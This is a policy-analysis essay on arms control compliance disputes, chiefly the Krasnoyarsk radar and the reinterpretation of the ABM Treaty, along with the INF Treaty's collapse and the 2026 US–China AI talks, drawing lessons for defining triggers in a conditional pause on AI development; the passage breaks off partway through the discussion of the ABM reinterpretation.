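# Arms control compliance disputes over ambiguous obligations and their lessons for AI pause triggers

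## How a treaty term becomes a compliance dispute

A conditional pause in AI development is a commitment to halt specified work for as long as a rival does the same. It needs a trigger, the defined conduct or event that ends the pause or permits a response. Governments have never run such an arrangement for AI, but they have experience with arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) each accepted limits on its weapons on condition that the other kept to them. They then disagreed, sometimes for years, about whether the other side had complied. Several of those disputes arose because the two governments read a word or a rule differently.

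Suppose two governments agree to stop training AI models more powerful than those they already have. Eight months later, one of them finds a very large new data centre, with its own power station, in satellite pictures of the other's territory. When asked to explain, the rival says the site runs existing models for paying customers. Much of the hardware that serves a finished model to users can also train a new one, so the pictures fit this explanation and cheating equally well. If the rival is cheating, it gains an advantage every week the first government waits. But if the first government restarts its own training and the rival was honest, the first government has broken the pause and given the rival a good reason to restart too.

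Every case of this sort raises three questions:

1. What does the term mean? "Training" might or might not include further work on a model that existed before the pause, and "more powerful" might refer to test scores or to the amount of computing.
2. What happened? Somebody has to establish which computations the rival ran at the site.
3. What follows? The accuser might be free to resume everything, or only to demand an explanation. There may also be a cure, meaning specified steps by which a party in breach returns to compliance.

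In a textual dispute, the parties know the facts but disagree about what an agreed term means, whereas in a factual dispute the term is clear and they disagree about what a party did. If both governments had a complete and honest log of everything the data centre did and still disagreed about whether the rival broke the pause, their dispute would be textual, and no number of inspectors would end it. If the log settled the disagreement, the dispute would be factual, and a better definition would not have helped.

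Real disputes are often about both the meaning of a term and the facts. An accused government can deny the act and, when the evidence becomes too strong, argue that the agreement permitted it. A vague term also makes the facts harder to establish, because investigators do not know which facts they need. Even governments that agree on the meaning and the facts can disagree about whether the violation was serious enough to justify the response.

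### The two treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range ballistic missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 26 May 1972, and it took effect on 3 October. They reasoned that a country able to shoot down incoming missiles gives its rival a motive to build more, and they described limits on defences in the preamble as a way to curb the race in offensive weapons.

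The United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to build a missile defence covering its whole territory, according to an overview of the treaty by NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Each could defend two sites, its capital and a field of missile silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at each site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States chose the missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

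The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal. His administration wanted to test and build defences that the treaty prohibited, and it did not base its decision on a Russian violation. The treaty allowed either party to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a class of weapon, whereas the ABM Treaty had only capped one. The Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20 missile in the mid-1970s, and NATO had responded by stationing American missiles in Western Europe. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles,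 nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They signed it on 8 December 1987, it took effect on 1 June 1988, and they had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline of 1 June 1991.

In July 2014 the United States first alleged that Russia had violated this treaty's ban with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it and made counter-charges. On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States had found Russia in "material breach" and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019, President Vladimir Putin announced a Russian suspension shortly afterwards, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August. When President Donald Trump first announced in October 2018 that he would end the treaty, he cited both the alleged Russian breach and China's missiles, which the treaty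 did not limit.

### The law on meaning and breach

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the general rules for interpreting and ending treaties. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and the convention does not apply to treaties that states concluded before they joined. But the International Court of Justice treats the articles on interpretation as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention. American officials have also long accepted many of the convention's provisions as customary law.

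Under Article 31, a reader starts from the ordinary meaning of the words and interprets them in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. "Context" covers the rest of the text, including the preamble and annexes, and any agreement the parties made about the treaty when they concluded it. For example, Article III of the ABM Treaty allowed two sites, and the parties agreed in a separate Agreed Statement that these must be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. Such documents are part of the agreed record, which consists of the statements, definitions and minutes that both sides accept as evidence of what they meant. A memorandum that one delegation wrote for its own files is not part of that record.

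Under Article 31, interpreters also consider any agreement the parties reached after signature on how to read a clause, and any later practice that shows they share an understanding of it. One government's practice alone is not enough. If the parties intended a word to have a special meaning, that meaning prevails, but the side asserting it has to prove that intent.

Article 32 allows interpreters to consult the negotiating history, which includes the drafts and minutes of the talks and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. They may use this material to confirm a meaning already reached under Article 31, but it can determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. A government that finds the plain text inconvenient therefore has an incentive to call it ambiguous, because it can then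 use the negotiating history to argue for a different meaning. In a long negotiation, each delegation will usually have said something that its government can later cite in support.

Suppose the data centre's log shows that the rival spent months improving a model it had finished before the pause. The accuser argues from the treaty's purpose, saying that the parties wanted to prevent more powerful models and this work produced one. The rival cites the parties' practice, since both sides kept updating their old models after the pause began and neither objected. Both arguments are reasonable under Article 31, whose rules constrain the debate but may well leave it unresolved.

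Under Article 60, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending it in whole or in part. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty in a way the convention does not allow, or if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The second test depends on the importance of the provision and sets no explicit threshold for the size of the violation, so lawyers can disagree about whether a small infringement of a central rule is material. After a lesser breach, the treaty stays in force and the injured party is limited to proportionate countermeasures under the general law of state responsibility.

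Even a material breach does not end a treaty automatically. The injured party has to invoke the breach as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires that party to notify the other of its claim and, except in cases of special urgency, allow at least three months for an objection. If the other party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. A treaty may also contain its own withdrawal clause, as the ABM Treaty did, and a government can use both routes at once. In February 2019 the United States suspended the INF Treaty on the ground of Russia's breach and in the same announcement gave six months' notice of withdrawal.

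### Monitoring without a judge

Both treaties relied on national technical means for evidence of what happened. These are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote methods of monitoring a treaty partner. Article XII of the ABM Treaty gave each party the right to use them. It also forbade each party to interfere with the other's means or impede them through deliberate concealment. The ban on concealment was a substantial concession for two secretive military establishments.

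The INF Treaty added inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association, each side inventoried the other's missiles at the start and sent observers to watch their destruction. During the first three years, each could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at designated sites. The right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001, though satellite surveillance continued. By the time of the American accusation in 2014, neither side had been able to inspect missiles under the treaty for 13 years.

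Satellites can reliably show features that the other side can check without knowing anyone's intentions, such as the location of a site or the number of launchers on it. They are much worse at establishing what an object is for. A government that publishes a picture or an intercepted signal also shows its rival what its sensors can do. The accuser may therefore have better proof than it is willing to release, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is withholding strong proof or has only weak proof.

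Great powers have not given any court the authority to hear evidence, interpret the treaty and order a remedy in arms control disputes, as a judge would in an ordinary contract dispute. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if the states concerned consent through a treaty clause, a standing declaration or an agreement for that case. Neither the ABM Treaty nor the INF Treaty contained such a clause; each set up a consultative commission of the parties instead. The United States withdrew its standing acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the mid-1980s, after Nicaragua had sued it. Neither Russia nor the People's Republic of China has a standing declaration in force. Nor could a judgment be dependably enforced, because enforcement falls to the United Nations Security Council, where all three countries hold a veto.

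Each party therefore judges its own case. A government that suspends a treaty over a breach that never occurred is itself in breach, even if it acted in good faith, but no one has the authority to rule that it is. Other states can only react. On the day of Pompeo's announcement, the NATO allies stated for the first time that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, but they did not comment on his 60-day ultimatum. Their statement was the closest the case came to a verdict, and it came only from allies of the United States.

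### US–China talks on AI at the end of 2026

A pause among the leading AI powers would have to include the United States and China. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. After the first meeting, in Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

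The September summit in Washington tasked that dialogue with exchanging views on risks and benefits, and added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), give the dialogue different names. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would warrant use of the channel or what each side would have to report. Trump was explicit that he had not agreed to slow down, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

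Expectations rose somewhat before the November meeting in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) observed that he left open in his speech whether the incident channel was working yet.

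Trump and Xi met on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump went further and told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

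The one concrete item came from Bessent, who said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. The two governments have not settled which operations count as major or how much human participation would suffice, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both governments confirm the understanding, it concerns the use of AI in war and does not limit the development of more capable models.

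A 2026 analysis in the national security magazine War on the Rocks classified the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. They lack verification and enforcement and, according to the analysis, would restrain neither country's AI work. It also described little interest among the great powers in new arms control of any kind after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Shenzhen announcements give little reason to revise that judgment. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and at the summit Trump spoke against "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

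Neither the US nor China has announced a pause, a ceiling on training or any other binding limit on AI development. The proposed triggers for a pause between them therefore have no agreed text, and there is no record of how either side would interpret one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

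## The Krasnoyarsk radar and rules that depend on purpose

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a large radar that the Soviet Union had been building for several years near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The United States said the radar violated the ABM Treaty, which Soviet officials denied until the foreign minister admitted it in 1989. The two sides argued about the radar's purpose, not its location or the direction it faced, because the treaty allowed one sort of large radar in the Siberian interior and prohibited another that could look much the same from above.

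### What the treaty said about large radars

A missile defence needs radars to find incoming warheads and guide interceptors towards them, and large radars take years to build. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a September 1988 memorandum by two American officials, Nitze and Timbie, explained that both sides recognised this in 1972 and limited radars for that reason. A government that wanted to defend its whole territory would have to start on the radars first, and its rival would see the work and have time to respond.

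Both governments wanted early-warning radars to protect against surprise attack, but a radar that can detect warheads at long range may also help direct interceptors. To address this, Article VI(b) committed each party not to deploy early-warning radars in the future except "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", according to the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. A radar on the border that faces outward gives warning of an attack but contributes little to the defence of the interior.

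Agreed Statement F, which the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day of signature, covered phased-array radars. These steer their beams electronically from a fixed face and can track many objects at once. According to the text in FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the parties agreed not to deploy any with a "potential" above 3 million watt-square-metres, with certain exceptions. Potential meant the radar's average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, so a radar emitting an average of 10,000 watts through a 300-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. The parties had used the same figure in Agreed Statement B for the potential of the smaller of the two large radars that each could have at a missile field.

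The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions President Ronald Reagan approved for the 1988 review of the treaty, lists five uses for which a party could exceed the limit.

| Permitted use of a large phased-array radar | What made the radar lawful |
|---|---|
| Missile defence | Location inside a permitted deployment area |
| Testing of missile defences | Location at an agreed test range |
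| Early warning of missile attack | Location on the national periphery, facing outward |
| Tracking objects in outer space | Purpose alone |
| Verification by national technical means | Purpose alone |

The treaty made an early-warning radar's legality depend on its location and the direction it faced, both visible to a satellite, but allowed either party to build a space-tracking radar anywhere and point it in any direction. In a January 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration acknowledged that the treaty permitted space-tracking radars "without regard to location or orientation" (Reagan Library, 1984).

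The exemption was a purpose test, a rule whose application depends on what an object or activity is for. Article VI(b) also contained one. Its conditions on location and orientation applied only to radars "for early warning", so an accuser had to establish that purpose before the photographs could prove a violation. A radar in the middle of Siberia would violate the treaty if its purpose was to watch for missiles, but an identical radar next to it would be lawful if its purpose was to track satellites.

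Even a radar in the right place could be illegal, depending on its purpose. In August 1987 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency drafted answers for Senator Jesse Helms, who suspected that the whole Soviet radar network was the base for a national missile defence. According to the draft, which Staples circulated to other agencies in *Response to Senator Helms' Soviet ABM Compliance Questions* (1987), the Soviet radars on the periphery were legal if they were for early warning and prohibited if they served none of the permitted purposes.

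### A cheaper site and a cover story

Soviet early-warning coverage had a gap to the north-east, towards the northern Pacific, where American missile submarines could operate. *The Big Five* (1995), by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two former Soviet experts who had worked on arms control negotiations, describes how their government chose to fill it. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, summarised their account in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). Builders at a permitted site such as Norilsk, in the Arctic, would have faced brutal weather and had no infrastructure, so Krasnoyarsk was far easier. Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff swung the decision towards Krasnoyarsk after much internal debate, and cost was the determining factor. Officials could say that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a cover story that Krepon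 calls "not entirely false".

The book is an insiders' recollection, but American intelligence officials had reached the same explanation while the radar was being built. Kaplan (1985), in *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, reported their view that a station much closer to the coast would have been stuck in frozen tundra and very hard to maintain. The Soviet Union did have a lawful alternative, since two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same job, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*.

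American satellites found the site late, which the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed to cloud and the long Arctic night. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner on the treaty's consultative commission, asked the Soviet Union to stop construction until the two sides had resolved the question. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless". Gertz (1985) reported this exchange from a leaked classified report in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Starodubov claimed both of the exemptions that depended on purpose alone, saying that the radar's specific mission was to track objects in space, including manned Soviet spacecraft, and that it would also help to verify how the two sides used space.

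American officials could not observe the radar's purpose, so they asked which purpose best explained the features they could observe. The radar resembled others that the Soviet Union had described as early-warning radars. Its face was tilted for long-range search along the horizon, where missiles first come into view, and it closed the main gap in Soviet warning coverage. It would have been poorly suited to space tracking because it could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed, and it would see satellites in medium and high orbits infrequently.

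Soviet officials responded to the argument about the tilt by suggesting that the beam's "electrical axis" would point in a different direction from the antenna face. A phased array can steer its beam this way, and nobody could check the claim until the radar began transmitting. The State Department replied that the antenna face would still work best near the horizon, however the operators steered the beam.

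A radar of this type can, to some extent, both detect missiles and track satellites, and American officials conceded that this one might track some satellites. Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* of March 1987 therefore charged that the radar was "primarily designed" for detecting and tracking ballistic missiles. Agreed Statement F does not contain the word "primarily". It exempts radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" and has no rule for a radar with two uses. The American reading was sensible, since otherwise a party could legalise any large radar by occasionally using it to track a satellite, but the negotiators had left that reading to be inferred. The lack of a rule for dual uses would matter equally in an AI pause that exempted computing for safety research.

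The American finding hardened. In January 1984 the administration said the radar was "almost certainly" a violation. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a directive issued that February, dropped the qualifier. It referred to further evidence received through 1984 but described no new feature of the radar. It said that continuing construction and the lack of a credible alternative explanation had reinforced the American view of the radar's purpose. In effect, the administration presumed a breach unless the Soviet Union showed otherwise, although the treaty contained no such rule. The argument still persuaded Congress, and in February 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution that called the radar a clear violation and asked the Soviet Union to dismantle it.

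Accounts from those years differ widely on how far the radar stood from the border, mostly because they measure to different borders. The State Department put it more than 700 km from the nearest border and 4,600 km from the north-eastern border it faced. Gertz's figure of more than 450 miles (about 720 km) is the distance to Mongolia, the closest neighbour. *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, gives "almost 3,000 miles", which is the distance to the north-eastern border and agrees with the State Department's figure. Kaplan wrote that the site was about 600 miles (970 km) inside Soviet borders but did not say which border he meant. These differences did not affect the legal argument, because 700 km from the border is not the periphery on any reading. But the treaty set no maximum distance, and a radar 100 km inland might have started a dispute about what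 "periphery" meant.

Twenty senators made a graver charge in a 1988 letter to Reagan. They wrote that the radar was probably meant for battle management, which means directing interceptors against incoming warheads. They pointed out that the inland site sacrificed at least six minutes of warning, which made little sense for a radar meant only to give warning. According to Kaplan, a classified 1984 CIA report had concluded otherwise. The radar faced the wrong way to track American land-based missiles, it would operate at a frequency that nuclear explosions disrupt, and it had one face, while Soviet missile-defence radars had four. The inland site was also cheaper to build on, which explains the lost warning time.

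The Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty whether it was meant for early warning or battle management. An early-warning radar at that site breached Article VI(b), and a battle-management radar there would have been outside any permitted area. Only the exemptions for space tracking and verification could have made it lawful. The radar's purpose did affect how dangerous the violation was, and so how strong a response it deserved.

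### The visit and the admission

Soviet officials had privately conceded the point by the end of 1986. In an internal note of 24 December, Katayev (1986), a Central Committee official who worked on arms control, wrote that building the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b). He explained that the antenna faced the interior to cover the north-eastern direction of missile attack. He added that Soviet officials had given the Americans many explanations involving space, which the Americans disputed.

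The Soviet public position did not change. In September 1987 the Soviet government let three Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the site with staff and two scientists. They were the first Westerners to see the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported that they spent about four hours there, took some 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. They found that the construction was shoddy and at least two years from completion, and they saw no sign that the builders had hardened the walls against a nuclear blast. Their hosts told them that the radar was for tracking satellites.

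The visit gave good evidence about the state of the buildings and weakened the battle-management theory, but it could not settle whether the radar was for early warning or space tracking. *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, said the radar had no transmitting or receiving equipment inside, not even antennas. Inspectors who want to learn what a machine is for need to see it working, or at least complete. The State Department said the visit had not changed its conclusion.

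The Soviet government eventually confirmed the radar's purpose itself. In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker, at a meeting in Wyoming, that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar and that the Soviet Union had built it there for convenience and to save money. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that building the station was an "open violation" of the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station". The Americans had correctly inferred the radar's purpose from its location, angle and coverage. Katayev's note shows that at least one Soviet official had accepted that inference nearly three years before the admission.

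### Whether an unfinished radar was deployed

Downey and his colleagues said only that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". Article VI(b) forbids a party to "deploy" early-warning radars in the wrong place, and they thought a party has not deployed a radar that cannot yet operate.

The opinion article in the Los Angeles Times rejected this because the treaty expressly counts facilities under construction. But Article II(2) counts items "under construction" only if they are components of an ABM system, meaning interceptors, launchers and ABM radars. A radar counts as an ABM radar if a party has built and deployed it for a missile-defence role or if it is of a type tested in that role. An early-warning radar meets neither condition, so Article II(2) does not settle when a party has deployed one. The visitors could even have used the clause to support their argument, since the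 negotiators included "under construction" there but left it out of Article VI.

The reason for the radar limits supports counting a radar as deployed before it is finished. *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, a paper the National Security Council staff prepared in July 1988 for Powell, then Reagan's national security adviser, records that all the agencies considered the ban on such radars essential to the treaty. Because a radar takes years to build, its construction gives warning that a party is moving towards a nationwide defence. If a radar counted as deployed only once it was switched on, the other side would have no right to complain during those years. According to the opinion article, the American definition of "deploy" was "to site or locate at a particular place", which fits an unfinished building.

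American officials applied the same approach in a second case. In 1987 they accused the Soviet Union of deploying two older radars, which it had moved from a test range to an electronics plant near Gomel, in Belarus. Neither radar was operational, but the State Department treated work on a pedestal for one of them as "initiation of deployment". The Gomel case was easier to make under the treaty's text, because the United States held that the Soviet Union had tested both radars in a missile-defence role, which made them ABM components to which the words "under construction" applied.

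The best evidence on Krasnoyarsk comes from the Soviet side. Katayev wrote that building the radar contradicted Article VI(b), and Shevardnadze told parliament that its construction was the violation. By 1989 both governments were reading "deploy" to include construction, although this was not written in the treaty.

When a rule counts construction as a violation, the accuser has to judge purpose when there is least evidence of it, since a foundation reveals very little. This was less difficult at Krasnoyarsk because the antenna's direction was built into the structure and became visible long before any electronics arrived. The physicist Michael Lewis argued in *Krasnoyarsk radar*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in 1985, that the treaty had succeeded in this respect, because its drafters had written it so that cheating "would become apparent long before it became militarily significant".

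### Thule, Fylingdales and Vardo

The Soviet Union also complained about American radars. Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in northern England, had early-warning radars of an older type before 1972. In the 1980s the United States replaced the one at Thule with a large phased array and planned to do the same at Fylingdales. In November 1987 six senior Soviet officials, including Shevardnadze, argued in a paper for the leadership, *Considerations on Issues Relating to "Violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), that Article VI forbids phased-array warning radars outside a party's national territory. They dismissed "all other" American accusations as biased but did not defend the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar.

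This dispute was about the treaty's wording, since both sides agreed that the new radars were for early warning and stood abroad. The American defence rested on the words "in the future" in Article VI(b). Officials argued that because the old radars existed before the treaty, the article protected the two sites as well as the equipment on them in 1972. They said that replacing the equipment was modernisation and so did not count as "deployment".

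That is a possible reading of Article VI(b), but it is harder to fit to Agreed Statement F, which lacks the words "in the future". The statement covers every phased array above the limit unless an exception applies, and the exception for early warning refers back to Article VI, which allows a new radar only at the edge of the party's own territory. Article VII raises a further difficulty because it expressly lets the parties modernise and replace "ABM systems or their components", and the United States insisted that the radars at Thule and Fylingdales were not ABM components. A reader could reasonably conclude that the negotiators gave the parties no such right for early-warning radars.

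American officials answered that neither side had proposed a limit on modernising old warning radars, so the treaty did not need to grant permission. They also noted that the Soviet Union had claimed the right to replace its own ageing radars with phased arrays. This second argument is weaker than it seems, because the new Soviet radars other than Krasnoyarsk stood on the country's periphery and faced outward, where Article VI(b) would have allowed them anyway. The appeal to the treaty's object was better, because the negotiators had wanted to keep large radars out of each country's interior while preserving early warning, and a radar in Greenland does not threaten that aim.

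The Los Angeles Times opinion article, which also harshly criticised Krasnoyarsk, called Thule "almost surely" a violation. It added that the new Fylingdales radar would stand near the old one, not on the same spot, which would weaken the argument that the site was protected. The Soviet complaint was reasonable given the treaty's text. It did not make Krasnoyarsk lawful, though, and Soviet officials mainly used it to bargain, offering to mothball their radar if the United States mothballed both of its own.

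They also questioned American radars within the United States. Each PAVE PAWS warning radar on the country's edges covers an arc of 240 degrees, and the State Department expected Soviet delegates to ask whether that made "oriented outward" meaningless. It told its negotiators to reply that the wide arc reduced the number of sites needed to watch the oceans. So parties can still dispute an observable feature when the text does not specify how to measure it.

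The Soviet complaint about a radar at Vardo, in the far north of Norway, also concerned its purpose. Soviet delegates raised it at the 1988 review, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, saying that the new radar's emissions were close to those of American missile-defence radars. Officials in Washington told the American delegation not to mention the site in its reports because it was sensitive. About 12 years later, the Russian defence ministry protested about Globus II, a larger radar at Vardo, 60 km from the Russian border, which the United States had built and handed to Norway's military intelligence service. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty*, American and Norwegian officials said that it tracked debris in orbit.

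A Russian general called this "especially outrageous" from a government that had made Moscow abandon Krasnoyarsk. Like the Americans in that dispute, he argued from the radar's location, saying that anyone who wanted to watch debris would build near the equator, not beside a Russian missile range and the Northern Fleet. Theodore Postol, a radar expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed about the location and said the radar violated the "spirit" of the treaty. Norway's defence minister described the radars as debris monitors but declined to discuss their intelligence tasks, which were classified.

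The treaty text supported Russia's case less than the comparison suggests. Part of the accusation was that Globus II spied on Russian missile tests, but watching tests is a standard use of national technical means, and Agreed Statement F exempts radars used for that purpose wherever they are. Russia would have had to show that the radar served early warning or missile defence, and that the United States was still responsible for it after the transfer to Norway. The general's description of it as "the last link" in a chain of radars for a future American missile defence was a claim about what the United States would do later.

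### What had to come down

The Reagan administration considered declaring a material breach, which would have let it suspend treaty provisions. Most of the officials Powell's staff consulted in July 1988 thought Krasnoyarsk met the definition, because the work already done had used up some of the warning time. But no agency wanted to suspend anything, and opponents argued that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak. The administration pressed the Soviet Union to correct the violation and refused to conclude new treaties on strategic or space weapons while the radar stood.

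The treaty did not specify how to correct the violation. Article VIII requires the parties to destroy or dismantle prohibited ABM systems and components, but a warning radar was neither. Work at the site had probably stopped by then, because the Soviet Union announced a halt in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). The newspaper's report on Shevardnadze's speech dates the halt to October 1988, but American papers were already reporting the Soviet claim in the summer of that year. The State Department held that even a complete freeze would not correct the violation. It wanted the Soviet Union to demolish the transmitter and receiver buildings and blow up their foundations, and it told its delegates to reject any plan that only removed equipment.

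At the review in August 1988, Viktor Karpov, the Soviet foreign ministry's head of arms control, proposed several remedies short of dismantling the radar. He told the American delegate, General William Burns, that his government recognised that the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to fit electronic or physical baffles that would restrict the beam to space tracking, and to let American inspectors confirm it. When Burns showed no interest, Karpov suggested that the two countries run the station together to track objects in deep space. Baffles would have limited the radar's capability while they stayed in place, and joint operation would have let Americans see how it was used. The United States refused because neither proposal restored what officials called "lead time protection". If the Soviet Union later removed the baffles or sent the Americans home, it would have a nearly finished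 radar.

Nitze and Timbie turned this objection into two criteria the following month. The Soviet Union had to eliminate the early-warning capability at the site. It also had to restore the lead time, so that building a prohibited radar there would again take as long as the parties had assumed in 1972. In a 1987 draft, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a new ABM radar would take at least three to five years to build and bring into operation, which gives a rough idea of the lead time at stake.

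Under these criteria, the Soviet Union had to remove the transmitter antenna, the receiver antenna and the two buildings that carried them. It might be able to keep the power supply and various support structures for other uses. The memorandum did not mention the foundations that the earlier instructions had singled out, and it left the details to experts from both sides. Unlike the exemption in Agreed Statement F, this test did not require anyone to establish what the Soviet Union intended. Inspectors could look at what remained and estimate how many years of visible work it would take to turn it into a working radar.

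## The reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty and technology the text did not foresee

In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to do more than earlier administrations had said. It was then accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the same treaty at Krasnoyarsk. Both governments knew broadly what the Americans were working on, but they disagreed about whether the treaty's ban on testing missile defences in space covered lasers and other weapons that nobody could build in 1972.

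The administration had a practical reason to raise the question. In March 1983 Reagan had announced a programme, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to find out whether the United States could defend itself against ballistic missiles. Many of the designs put lasers, particle beams or small rockets in orbit. Any reading of the treaty allowed laboratory research, but scientists would eventually want to test a device in space against a realistic target.

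### The three provisions at issue

The text in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* defines an ABM system in Article II as one for stopping long-range ballistic missiles, or parts of them, in flight. The definition continues with the words "currently consisting of" and a list of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In Article V, which has no exception for new technology, each party promises "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based.

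Agreed Statement D of 1972, which FAS reproduces, covers ABM systems "based on other physical principles" with components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars. If such systems "are created in the future", the parties are to discuss specific limits in their consultative commission and agree on them by amending the treaty. The stated aim is to prevent either party from deploying ABM systems except as Article III provides. Article III permits only interceptors, launchers and radars at fixed sites.

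The narrow (or traditional, or restrictive) reading holds that Article II defines an ABM system by its function. An orbiting laser meant to destroy missiles therefore counts as one, and Article V prohibits developing or testing it. The broad reading permits more because it limits Article II to systems made of interceptors, launchers and radars. The laser then falls outside Article V and is limited only by Statement D, which restricts deployment. Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, pointed out that the two camps agreed about most of the treaty and differed only on the last case in this table.

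| Device and location | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors, launchers and radars at fixed land sites | Testing at agreed ranges and limited deployment | Same |
| Interceptors, launchers and radars at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms | No development, testing or deployment | Same |
| Lasers and other new technology at fixed land sites | Development and testing allowed; deployment only after amendment | Same |
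| Lasers and other new technology at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms | No development, testing or deployment | Development and testing allowed; deployment only after amendment |

### The announcement and the retreat

The idea that the text left room for SDI was already circulating in Washington. In April 1985, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* called the treaty ambiguous about technologies that researchers investigated after ratification. That autumn Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser and a former judge, wrote a study supporting the broad reading in about two and a half weeks. He consulted only one of the treaty's American negotiators, Paul Nitze, who was by then an arms control adviser to Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz. Nitze had publicly defended the narrow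 reading as recently as May.

Senior officials discussed Sofaer's study on 4 October. Two days later Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on the television programme *Meet the Press* that the treaty "approved and authorized" testing and development involving new physical concepts and ruled out only deployment. According to Harbour, the statement surprised Shultz, and the public record does not show whether McFarlane had cleared it with Reagan.

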